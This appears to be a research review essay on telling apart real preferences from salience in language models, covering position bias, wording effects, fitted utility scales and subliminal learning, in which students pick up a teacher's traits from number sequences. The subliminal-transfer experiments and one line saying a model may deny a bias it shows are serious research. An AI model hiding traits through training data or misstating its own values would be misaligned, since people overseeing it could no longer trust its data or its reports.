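| A: eagle, B: owl | Owl | Eagle | Eagle |
| B: owl, A: eagle | Owl | Owl | Eagle |
| B: eagle, A: owl | Owl | Eagle | Owl |

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to choose one of four identifiers (ZK, MP, RV and QT) and explained that the identifiers had no meaning. Each model received 50 requests, with the identifiers in varying orders. Grok 3 chose the first-listed option all 50 times. It chose RV 11 times, about as often as chance would predict, so a count of labels alone would suggest little bias. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers and the first-listed option in only 10. If RV had always been listed first, the two models' answers would have looked almost the same.

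Across 59 model versions, models chose some labels significantly more often than others in 743 of 1,053 tests. This happened more often with meaningful words such as "risky" (299 of 381 tests) than with arbitrary identifiers (199 of 363). In 711 tests of position, models chose the first-listed option significantly more often than chance in 266 and significantly less often in 211. Researchers therefore have to swap the order for each model they test, because no standard correction would fit them all.

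Command's bias towards RV also shows that swapping the order of the options can't always distinguish a bias from a preference. The model picked RV wherever it appeared, as it would if it preferred RV, but there is no reason to think it favours RV over QT in any other respect. A fine-tuned model that picks "owl" in every position might have the same kind of bias.

A strong position bias can also hide a preference. If Grok 3 had slightly preferred one identifier, its 50 choices of the first option would not have revealed it, but the probabilities it assigned to each option might have. Suppose a model picks the first option 99.9% of the time when that option is the owl and 99% of the time when it is the eagle. The odds differ by a factor of about ten, but a sample of 50 answers would probably miss the difference.

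New labels can change a model's answers even to questions that have a correct answer. On 50 reasoning questions, GPT-4o scored 39 with both the original and the new labels, but 11 of its answers changed, including five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Some of this was randomness, since four answers differed when Satla and Nagaraj repeated the original questions unchanged. Preference tests need the same kind of repeat, or researchers may mistake randomness for an effect of the label.

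### How much the wording matters

Results depend on how the researcher asks, even when the order of the options is balanced. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities, where no answer is correct. For each kind of item, they presented each of about 200 pairs in both orders with 50 different questions, such as "Which of the two names do you find more appealing?", which gave roughly 20,000 comparisons per model.

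All five models shared some tendencies, such as picking the larger number in 70 to 79% of comparisons. Other tendencies were specific to one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name that came first 82% of the time, while the other models did so 51 to 57% of the time.

The wording of the question could strengthen, weaken or reverse these tendencies. In an extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "Regarding these two cities, which one would you put first?" with the city that comes first in the alphabet. That is a sensible reading of the question, but it is unrelated to which city the model prefers. Most effects of wording had no such obvious explanation. In Claude Haiku's choices between numbers, the wording accounted for 19.5% of the variation and the particular pair for only 9.9%. For names, the wording accounted for 6.7% and the pair for 42.2%.

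Blumer and colleagues also measured how consistent the choices were. They arranged the items in the order that contradicted the fewest choices, then counted the remaining contradictions. The "put first" question gave the most consistent answers, with only 0.2% of the choices between numbers contradicting the best order. The least consistent answers came from a question that asked directly about liking, "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", where a third of the choices contradicted it. The model could answer the "put first" question by sorting the numbers, and a model that follows a rule like this can be very consistent without preferring anything.

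The study also provides a rough check on salience. If models picked the more familiar name, more common names should win more often. But names that were more common in the 2020 US census won only 45 to 52% of comparisons, close to chance. Recent popularity mattered much more. Names more popular among babies born in 2020 won 65 to 75% of comparisons, while those more popular in 1960 won 34 to 42%. This is some evidence against a simple effect of familiarity. However, all the names were among the 100 most common for women or men, so all were familiar, and the names of today's babies may be more prominent in recent text.

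Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the list of fictional cities, so the list's order could be used to check whether the names it listed first were also chosen more often. When people list things, naming one early is a sign of a strong association. The list was grouped by theme, and the Gemini models chose cities from earlier themes in less than 44% of comparisons with cities from later themes. Within a theme, Gemini 3 Flash chose the earlier city slightly more often, in 56% of comparisons. Across almost all wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured names from ancient history and mythology, such as Rome and Atlantis, over names based on medieval trades, such as Wainwright's Wheel. This could reflect either a liking for grand names or the greater familiarity of Rome.

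### What models say and what they select

A model's answer to a direct question may also differ from its choice in a realistic task. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, a study of how twelve models treat news outlets, research journals and online shops. They first asked directly which of two named outlets had higher journalistic standards. They then showed two news stories with the same meaning, attributed each to a different outlet, and asked which story had higher standards. They controlled for order, so a consistent choice had to come from the outlet's name.

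Agreement between the direct and indirect rankings varied widely by model and type of source, and the direct questions usually produced more extreme preferences. When asked directly about anonymous sources described only by their number of followers, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour those with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to those with more followers when it selected stories. Khan and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to test a model under conditions close to its actual use.

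They then used real news about 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models selected. An instruction not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist articles selected. The names could have had this influence because the models rated some outlets more highly or because some names stood out.

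One way to distinguish these explanations is to count how often each name appears in training data. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for outlets mentioned together with "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared with the phrase more often than CNN and the BBC, yet it ranked low and they ranked high. Appearing often with the phrase is therefore not enough to produce a high ranking. A stronger test of salience would count how often each outlet appears in any context.

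Their results for journals are also evidence against a fixed advantage for prominent names. Models picked the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. If they picked it only because it is famous, the two rates should be about equal. Salience could still explain the difference, however, since a medical topic makes a medical journal more salient.

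These choices concern quality, so they may reflect what a model believes more than what it favours. Yamin, Tang and colleagues address a similar problem in decisions under uncertainty in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask the model what it would do and how likely the possible facts are, then calculate which costs would best explain its decisions given those beliefs. For owls, a researcher could ask which animal the model expects the user to like, because a model that picks the owl to please the user would otherwise seem to prefer it.

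Forced choice can also create an apparent preference where the model has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how 24 models rank sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They derived one ranking from abstract questions about which value matters more and another from choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

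Leaving out these neutral answers made the two rankings agree better. In Llama 3.1 405B, their correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably because the remaining answers reflected stronger preferences. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models, because too few decisive choices remained. A test on owls should therefore report both the model's forced choices and how often it answers "no preference" when allowed to.

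The same gap appears in economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to one-off questions of the kind economists use with people to their choices in strategic games. The answers suggested that models put considerable weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment, while the choices in games implied less weight on both. Neither format necessarily reveals a model's "true" preference, but a preference that appears in only one format may be a habit of answering that format.

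### Fitting a utility scale to many choices

A single choice between an owl and an eagle gives little information, so some researchers collect thousands of choices and fit one scale to all of them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models in *Utility Engineering*, using 500 possible outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, usually repeating the question ten times with the outcomes in each order.

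They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much the model favours it. Because models don't always answer the same way, their method treats the utility of outcome x as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time. The researchers fit the scale to some of the choices and check how well it predicts the rest.

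Larger models had more coherent preferences by this measure. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". They hardly changed when a long software problem came before the question. These utilities were much more stable than the choices between numbers and names in Blumer and colleagues' study. The items may explain some of the difference, since a model has more basis for choosing between saving a child and saving a company's AI model than between 412 and 638.

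A model's choices can be coherent whether they reflect preference or salience. Suppose each outcome had a fixed salience and a model usually picked the more salient of two. Its choices would contain few cycles, stay consistent across languages and fit a utility scale well, but the scale would measure salience.

Mazeika and colleagues got better evidence by also comparing different numbers of lives saved in different countries. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b for N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The United States is presumably more salient than Japan to a model trained largely on English text, so if salience explained the choices, GPT-4o should have favored American lives. They add that a model may deny valuing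 one country's people more when asked outright.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have learned position bias as a way to express indifference when a question doesn't allow it. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to pick A in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick B. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and this made the fitted scales considerably better at predicting other choices. However, averaging would also improve the predictions if position bias were simply an error. The indifference explanation fits Grok 3, which had no reason to favour any of the four identifiers. But averaging would not remove Command's choice of RV, which would receive a high utility.

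### Choices that cost something

A model that chooses an option only because it is salient might switch if that choice carried a small penalty. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested this with three Claude models as part of research on AI welfare. They first asked each model what it would most like to talk about and counted the themes of its answers. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, consciousness was among the most common themes. They then put each model in a text-based environment with four rooms of letters. One room contained letters on the model's stated interests, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. They shuffled the rooms in each session. Each session began with a tour, so the model had visited every room before it chose.

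With no costs, Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its stated interests and about two from each of the other rooms. When entering the preferred room cost 20 coins and the critical room 2, Opus 4 still read more letters in the preferred room (6.0 against 4.0), while Sonnet 4 read almost equal numbers (3.8 and 3.6). When the critical room paid 20 coins and the preferred room 2, Opus 4 narrowly kept its preference, but Sonnet 4 read 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 on its interests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference without costs and mostly read critical letters when they paid best.

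The fee was a weak test of sacrifice because the models started with 200 coins, could buy nothing else with them, and paid only once to read every letter in a room. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also often misunderstood the costs. Separately, Tagliabue and Dung filled each model's preferred room with the themes it had mentioned most often. A salient topic would appear often in those answers and might then draw the model to the matching room. They present the agreement between stated interests and later choices as support for both measures, but it could come from salience.

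The critical room is the closest this experiment comes to testing avoidance. Without costs, Opus 4 read about as many critical letters (2.0) as coding problems (2.0) or repetitive tasks (2.1). It clearly favoured its stated interests, but it did not avoid criticism any more than ordinary work.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports three experiments in which 20 models had to complete the tasks they chose, so choosing a longer task meant doing more work. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. This is hard to explain by salience, which gives no reason to want less of one kind of task. The models also favoured tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when they can write anything. Salience fits this result better, since the models may just have picked topics that come up easily. Models with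 greater general capability had stronger and more coherent preferences.

*Social Priors* (2026) describes a version of this test with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks. The model has to begin its answer with the letter of the task it chooses and then do that task. The researchers measure the choice from the probabilities of the two letters, with each pair shown in both orders. They also let the model opt out, and set the utility of opting out at zero. Choices between two tasks show only which one the model favours more. With the opt-out as a zero point, a negative utility means that the model would rather not do the task at all.

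Another possible measure is a model's persistence. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task that leads to a donation, and counts how many times a model tries to send it. The number of attempts depended on who would receive the money. The researchers stopped each run after 300 turns. This limit affected 106 of the 850 runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly where the model was most persistent, so the real differences may be larger. It is unclear whether extra turns burden a model as extra work does a person. Still, persistence is very different from answering "A" or "B", and a habit of answering preference questions would not explain it.

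In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) obtained a very different result when they offered models their favoured outcomes as rewards. They first fitted utility scales for seven models, and the scales predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. Then they asked the models for essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

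Work done for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after an explicit appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons against work from the same prompt without the appeal. They also took account of what the sponsor would fund, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated cause. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the work over a prompt that offered nothing.

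Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that motivate a model. Their result doesn't show that the choices come from salience, because a model could consistently favour an outcome without writing better essays to get it. The models may also put the same effort into every request unless told otherwise. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects. According to Zhou and Ackerman, they found that preferences predicted the models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences seem to influence what models choose and recommend more than how well they perform tasks.

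### Which results count against salience

Consistency across wordings is the weakest of the usual signs of preference, because a salient option has an advantage whenever the model is asked to pick something good. None of the fifty questions in Blumer and colleagues' study is about which option the model would reject, and the standard question in *Utility Engineering* is only about which outcome it would prefer.

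"Which would you avoid?" is a much better test than "Which would you choose?" because the model's answer should switch to the other option if it has a preference, but not if the topic is only salient. Researchers should first check that the model can answer the negative question correctly by including pairs with an obvious answer, such as a holiday and a disease. Otherwise, a small model that ignores the word "avoid" would seem to have a salient topic when it has a preference.

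Researchers can also keep both names equally prominent, as Lehr and colleagues did with a job candidate who praised one language model and was dismissive of another. Because both names appeared, the presence of a name alone could not explain a higher rating.

Giving something up is good evidence of preference if the model would otherwise want it. A model has no reason to want coins it can't use, but it might want to avoid tedious work. A researcher could ask a fine-tuned model to choose between alphabetising 200 words about owls and writing a short poem about eagles, then vary the length of the list to find the point at which the model switches. Repeating the test with an animal that is salient to the model but not favoured would show how much of the sacrifice salience can produce. Zhao and Zhong told a teacher model to keep "lion" in mind, which suggests one way to create a model for this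 comparison.

### Choices that come from a role

A model could pass all of these tests because it is playing a character. Mazeika and colleagues began some questions to Llama 3.3 70B with "You are Joe Biden", or the same sentence with another American politician's name, and fitted a utility scale to the answers for each politician. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump 0.13. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* also describes personas of a single model that have radically different preferences.

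A model playing a role can show consistency, reversal and sacrifice together. If it was trained on many stories about devoted bird-watchers, it can predict that such a person would choose owls however the question was phrased, name something else when asked what to avoid, and accept a dull task for the sake of owls. Fine-tuning may teach a model to play this kind of character in every conversation. Salience alone would not explain that model's choices, because it would name owls when asked what to choose but not when asked what to avoid.

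Under a purely behavioural definition, a role that the model plays in every situation is a preference. Changing the role can show whether a preference depends on it. Lehr and colleagues changed GPT-4o's preference by telling it that it was Gemini. An auditor could do the same with a fine-tuned model by giving it a different name, or by asking it to answer as someone with no interest in birds, and then repeating the choices in both directions. If the model still chose owls, the preference would not depend on one character. If it stopped, the auditor would know which role produced the preference, but would still need to find out how often the model adopts that role in ordinary use.

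## Training experiments that vary the teacher's sentiment

Researchers can also separate salience from preference with a sentiment reversal. They fine-tune one student on numbers from a teacher that loves owls and another on numbers from a teacher that hates them, then ask both the same questions. If students acquire their teachers' preferences, the first should name owls as its favourite more often than the original model does, and the second less often. If owls only become more salient to the students, both should name them more often.

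A version of this comparison was possible with Kim and Choi's judges, but the effects were very small. Amjith and colleagues used ordinary number sequences, which can produce effects large enough to see in the students' answers.

### Cats, owls and crimson

All the teachers and students were copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that processes text and images. The researchers created each teacher with a system prompt. The hating prompt had the same structure as the loving one, with "hate" or "hatred" in place of "love" and "least favorite" in place of "favorite". A third prompt told the teacher that owls were always on its mind, without telling it to like or dislike them.

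Each teacher produced 100,000 training examples, ten times the usual number. The researchers trained several students per teacher, each with a different training seed, which fixes the random choices in training. In the cat experiment, they compared cat-loving and cat-hating teachers and sampled 250 answers from each student to questions such as "What animal do you love?"

| Model | Names a cat as an animal it loves | Names a cat as an animal it hates |
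|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of cat-loving teacher | 42% | 0% |
| Students of cat-hating teacher | 39% | 20% (0%, 0.4% and 60% in the three students) |

Students of the cat-hating teacher named cats as a loved animal in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. If they had learned to hate cats, they should have done so in fewer than 8%. This is strong evidence that the teacher's sentiment had little influence on that answer.

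The answers about hated animals are harder to interpret. Salience should make cats more common in these answers too, yet most students almost never named one. But the original model never did either, and when the starting rate is very low, even a large relative increase may not show up in a sample. On the question about loved animals, the rise from 8% to 39% multiplied the odds of naming a cat by about seven. If the original model's true rate of naming a cat as a hated animal were one in 10,000, the same increase would raise it to about one in 1,400, and a cat would probably still not appear in 250 answers.

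One student of the cat-hating teacher named a cat as a hated animal in 60% of its answers, so the average of 20% is not close to the rate of any of the three students. This student may have learned to hate cats, or cats may have become so salient to it that it named them regardless of the question. Its answers about loved animals would help to distinguish these explanations, but the three students' average of 39% is consistent with both. For example, the average would be 39% if this student never named a cat as a loved animal and the other two did so in about 58% of their answers.

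Owls and crimson gave a different result. When asked for a favourite, students of teachers that loved owls named owls in 9% of their answers, compared with 0% for students of teachers that hated owls. For crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%, so the odds of that answer were about 60 times higher when the teacher loved crimson. The contrast between owls and cats remained when Amjith and colleagues swapped the "favourite" and "love" questions, so the wording does not explain it.

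These figures suggest that the students acquired their teachers' preferences, but the probabilities make this less clear. On the favourite questions, students of hating teachers gave their teacher's animal or colour a log-probability 1.6 to 3.7 nats higher than the original model did, making it 5 to 40 times as probable. A student that had come to dislike it should have made it less probable. On questions about what the student hates, the log-probability also rose for every owl and crimson student, including those of loving teachers, as salience predicts.

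The large difference for crimson is still unexplained. Crimson may have become salient to students of the crimson-hating teacher while they also acquired some dislike of it, with salience having the greater effect. Alternatively, a hating teacher may transfer the colour less strongly. Crimson should gain more on the hate questions with a hating teacher than with a loving one if dislike transferred, and less if the transfer was only weaker.

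### Generated images and ambiguous pictures

Amjith and colleagues also tested the cat students by using them inside an image generator, Qwen-Image. Qwen-Image uses a copy of Qwen3-VL to turn a prompt into the internal activations that guide the picture. The researchers replaced this copy with a student and left the rest unchanged. They wrote four prompts about a loved animal, such as "An animal I love", and four about a hated one, such as "The animal I hate the most". They generated 48 images per prompt with each student, and another model judged whether each image showed a cat.

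| Increase in the share of cat images, in percentage points | Prompts about a loved animal | Prompts about a hated animal |
|---|---|---|
| Students of cat-loving teacher | 16.5 | 25.2 |
| Students of cat-hating teacher | 7.8 | 15.1 |

Both kinds of student named cats more often than the original model did on both sets of prompts. The cat-loving teacher had the larger effect, by 8.7 points on the love prompts and 10.1 on the hate prompts. The gap was therefore 1.4 points larger on the hate prompts, whereas it should have been smaller or reversed if sentiment had transferred. The cat-hating teacher seems to have produced a weaker version of the same effect, as in the second explanation for crimson.

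This evidence does not rule out a small transfer of sentiment. If the results on the two sets of prompts are independent, the published intervals imply that the loving teacher's advantage could have been up to about 5 points smaller on the hate prompts, or 8 points larger. The comparison also works only if the generator responds differently to "love" and "hate" in a prompt.

The effect was specific to the student's animal. On the prompt "My favorite animal", cat images rose by 5.7 points and lion images by 0.0 for students of a cat-loving teacher, while lion images rose by 4.7 points and cat images by 0.5 for students of a lion-loving teacher. Colours barely appeared in the images, so the image generator can't be used to test crimson, where the teacher's sentiment made the largest difference in text.

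In one test, students viewed series of pictures in which a photograph of one animal gradually faded into another, an animal emerged from grey noise, or a grey photograph gained colour. Of 30 students, 26 recognised their own teacher's animal or colour earlier than students of other teachers did, and 25 recognised it earlier than a student of a teacher without any trait.

Like Fazio's test with brand names hidden behind dots, this is better evidence of salience than of preference. But all 30 students had teachers that loved the animal. Students of teachers that hated it would probably also recognise it early if it had become salient, and a strong dislike could have the same effect.

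### Calculating salience and preference from two questions

Asking each student for both a favourite and a least favourite gives a rough estimate of how much of a change comes from salience and how much from preference. The log-odds of an answer are convenient for this:

log-odds of "owl" = log [ P(owl) / (1 − P(owl)) ]

If training raises the model's score for "owl" by some amount and leaves the scores of all other answers unchanged, the log-odds rise by the same amount. As with the margin between two names, half the sum of the rises on the two questions estimates salience, and half their difference estimates preference. In an invented example, the log-odds rise by 2.0 on "favourite" and 1.6 on "least favourite", so the estimates are (2.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 1.8 for salience and (2.0 − 1.6) / 2 = 0.2 for preference.

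Counting the student's answers could make a change that is mostly salience look like preference. If the original model named owls as its favourite 2% of the time and as its least favourite 0.1% of the time, the student would do so about 13% and 0.5% of the time. Salience accounts for nine-tenths of the rise on the favourite question, even though the student often calls owls its favourite and almost never its least favourite.

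The calculation assumes that owls become equally salient under both questions and that preference has equal and opposite effects on the two answers, but either assumption could be false. The students in the next table are also invented. All of them would show rises of 2.0 and 1.6, so the calculation would give each a preference of 0.2.

| What training did | Actual preference |
|---|---|
| Raised salience by 1.8 on both questions, and added a preference of 0.2 | 0.2 |
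| Raised salience by 2.0 when the question is positive and 1.6 when it is negative | None |
| Raised salience by 1.6, and added a liking that affects only the choice of a favourite | 0.4 |
| Raised salience by 1.6, and added a habit of answering "owl" to questions about favourites | None |

The second case is plausible because a teacher that loves owls may link them to pleasant things in general. The third is plausible because a model that almost never named owls as its least favourite animal would probably give the same answer after coming to like them.

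The calculation also fails if the word "least" doesn't affect the student's answers, because a preference then looks like salience. It fails too if training makes the model's usual favourites less likely, as happened to blue in Zhao and Zhong's students. Subtracting the change in a control student helps with this second problem if training on numbers affects both students in the same way.

Sentiment reversal can remove some of these errors. A habit that both kinds of student share, or a difference in salience between the questions, cancels when the researcher compares students of loving and hating teachers:

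transferred sentiment = ¼ × [ (rise on "favourite" − rise on "least favourite") with a loving teacher − (the same difference) with a hating teacher ]

In the first example, the difference with a loving teacher was 0.4. Suppose that a hating teacher's student shows rises of 1.7 and 1.5, a difference of 0.2. The transferred sentiment is then (0.4 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.05, a quarter of the original estimate. The other 0.15 does not depend on the teacher's sentiment. If the hating teacher's student had instead shown rises of 1.6 and 2.0, the formula would have given the full 0.2.

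The same reasoning applies to real data from the cat images, measured in percentage points instead of log-odds. The formula gives −0.35 points for transferred sentiment, compared with an average increase of about 16 points across the four conditions.

### Separating love from thinking about owls

The loving and hating prompts both contain the sentence "You think about owls all the time", so they mix preference with salience, as Blank and colleagues' cat prompt does. Even if love and hatred could each transfer on their own, the shared sentence might have a stronger effect and make the students look alike.

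Zhao and Zhong used the same instruction as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* for teachers meant to love a topic, so much of the evidence that students acquire preferences comes from prompts that combine topic salience with preference.

The teacher told only to think about owls shows what salience can do without an instruction to love or hate them. Testing the effect of love without the instruction to think about owls requires varying the two instructions separately. Deleting the instruction to think about owls would also reduce how often the prompt mentions them, so a better design uses two animals and always names both. One instruction sets which animal the teacher is told to love and which to hate, and the other sets which it is told to think about all the time, giving a two-by-two design with four teachers.

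The outcome is the change in the margin between "owl" and "eagle". In the table, *a* is the effect of thinking about one animal instead of the other, and *b* is the effect of loving one and hating the other.

| The teacher's instructions | Change on "favourite" | Change on "least favourite" |
|---|---|---|
| Loves owls, hates eagles, thinks about owls | a + b | a − b |
| Loves owls, hates eagles, thinks about eagles | −a + b | −a − b |
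| Hates owls, loves eagles, thinks about owls | a − b | a + b |
| Hates owls, loves eagles, thinks about eagles | −a − b | −a + b |

The most informative students are those whose teachers are prompted to love one animal and think about the other. Suppose a teacher is prompted to love eagles, and to hate owls but think about them. If its student's favourite shifts towards owls, salience has the stronger effect; if it shifts towards eagles, preference does. The standard loving prompt corresponds to the first row, where the two effects add up on the favourite question and so cannot be told apart.

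Kim and Choi tested part of this design using judges that liked sloths and disliked lemurs, or the reverse, but the results were inconclusive. Adding an instruction to think about one of the animals would show how large a salience effect the same procedure could detect.

Prompting a teacher to love owls may also make owls more salient to it, just as people think more about things when their attitudes toward them come to mind easily. Researchers should therefore test the teachers before training any students. A teacher prompted to love owls and think about eagles should choose owls when asked which is better, but mention eagles more often in stories. If it fails either test, the prompts haven't separated love from salience.

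### How many students and models a fair test needs

With only three students per teacher, one unusual student can change the conclusion, as it did for hated cats. The students may also be too alike, because Amjith and colleagues describe collecting one set of examples for each teacher and training students on it with different training seeds. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that most of the variation between students of Qwen2.5-7B came from the random seed for generating the numbers, and little from the training seed. Three students trained on the same numbers may therefore agree more closely than three students each trained on a fresh set. A more reliable test would have each teacher generate several sets.

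Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended on adapter rank. Students of cat-loving teachers named cats in 39.0% of their answers at rank 8 but 1.4% at rank 128. For eagles, the figure rose from 22.8% to 71.9%. If loving and hating teachers also have different optimal ranks, a comparison at one rank could make a difference in the strength of transfer look like a difference in sentiment. The probabilities may be less sensitive to rank. In Amjith and colleagues' students of loving teachers, the average gain fell only from 3.87 nats at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256, though this was a different model.

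The system prompt used during testing also affects the results. At rank 32, the wolf students of Nief and colleagues named wolves in 50.4% of their answers when they had the same system prompt as in training, which identified them as Qwen, and in 19.9% when a prompt identified them as ChatGPT. A preference or salience effect that depends on a few words at the start of a conversation is narrow. Researchers should therefore test both the favourite and the least-favourite question under several system prompts.

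It is also unclear how far results from prompted teachers generalise. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. Hadley and Gultepe compared prompted teachers with teachers given a steering vector instead. Both kinds of teacher gave students the same animal biases, but the students differed internally. A teacher that learned to hate something through fine-tuning might therefore transfer sentiment differently from one prompted to hate it.

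The numbers may contain information about the teacher's sentiment even when the student does not acquire that sentiment. Hu and colleagues recovered prompts naming the right animal even from data that barely changed the students trained on it. A hating teacher's numbers might likewise contain a trace of its hatred that ordinary fine-tuning does not transfer to the student.

### Equal mentions in ordinary fine-tuning

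Researchers can test the same distinction without a teacher by fine-tuning a model on text about owls. Drawing on Fazio's rehearsal experiments, they can keep the number of mentions equal and change only the evaluation. One model would train on sentences that praise owls and criticise eagles, and another on the same sentences with the names exchanged. The names would appear equally often and in the same positions, so a difference between the two models could not come from exposure. A third model, trained on neutral facts about both birds, would show the effect of mentions alone.

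The training sentences should not include "My favourite animal is the owl", because that would train the model on the answer to a test question. Even without that sentence, a model trained on a lot of praise for owls may learn only that people praise them, without coming to prefer them. The researchers would therefore need to test choices between owls and eagles, in both directions, as well as ask about favourites.

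*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* used a similar control for its teachers. Each teacher trained on 2,000 pairs of animal pictures with questions such as "Which image would you use as a logo?" One teacher learned to pick the target animal every time. The control teacher trained on the same pictures and questions but learned to pick the target exactly half the time. The teachers therefore had equal exposure to the target animal but learned to choose it at different rates.

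Both teachers then generated numbers for pictures of geometric shapes, and their students later chose among six animals. The largest difference was for pandas, which students of the panda-choosing teacher picked 40.4% of the time, against 30.5% for students of the control teacher. This difference fell from 9.9 points to 1.6 when the teachers sampled their numbers instead of always writing the most probable ones. Unequal exposure to pandas in the teachers' training can't explain these results, so the control teacher is a better comparison than a teacher without any prompt.

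But learning to choose pandas may still have made them more salient than learning to choose them half the time. The questions were about what to choose or keep, so the answers could reflect either salience or a preference. A third teacher could learn to pick the panda whenever someone asks which picture to throw away. If its students also chose pandas when asked what to keep, the training would have transferred salience.

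*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* contains the most direct published test of repeated mention. A teacher without a system prompt paraphrased 1,000 sentences that criticised dolphins and 1,000 that criticised eagles, and GPT-4.1 nano students trained on 10,000 paraphrases for ten rounds. The students named dolphins as their favourite in 34.4% of answers, against 31.8% for the original model, and eagles in 13.5%, against 14.0%. Neither difference was significant. When a teacher that loved the animal paraphrased the same sentences, its students named dolphins 18.1 percentage points more often and eagles 12.8 points more often than the neutral teacher's students did.

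The experimenters conclude that frequent mention did not simply prime students to answer "dolphin". Their result is good evidence that mentions alone do not explain the loving teacher's effect. It is weaker evidence that mentions have no effect on salience, because greater salience could have made dolphins more likely as a favourite while the criticism made them less likely, so that the two effects cancelled. A question about the least favourite animal would have revealed this, since both effects would make "dolphin" a more likely answer, but the experimenters asked only about favourites.

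The paraphrasing task may also have been a weak way to increase salience. Each request already contained the word "dolphin", so the student could predict it in the reply without becoming more likely to mention dolphins unprompted. Writing new sentences about animals would be a stronger test.

Exposure clearly affects answers in other settings. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of factual errors, describes further training on text that mentioned each person in exactly 40 sentences but varied how often people and institutions appeared together. This changed how likely the models were to give one candidate answer over another, only slightly in a Llama model but about ten times as much in a Ministral model. Because this is only a change in relative likelihood, the study is evidence about frequency and not about liking.

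Repetition can also affect evaluations. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), models rated repeated and new posts in a simulated social network. Qwen2.5-7B gave repeated posts higher ratings generally, which resembles the effect of mere exposure on people. GPT-5-nano showed no effect, while Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated posts as slightly more true but lower in other respects. Experimenters therefore can't assume that unequal exposure affects only salience, or that it affects every model in the same way.

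*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a result that looks more like salience. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, more common words scored significantly higher in two of ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing, and in eight of ten when it asked for the worst. A preference for common words should lower their scores when the question asks for the worst thing. The word frequencies come from ordinary English, so the result does not show what repeated mention in fine-tuning would do.

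None of these studies combines equal mentions, opposite evaluations and a question about dislikes. An experiment that did would be inexpensive and, unlike a study of subliminal learning, would not depend on faint patterns in numbers.

### When students learn from full probabilities

In the experiments on cats, owls and crimson, students learned from numbers that the teacher had sampled. This data contained the token the teacher produced at each point, but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. A student can instead learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Amjith and colleagues suggest that sentiment might transfer under these conditions, and cite a study by Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026).

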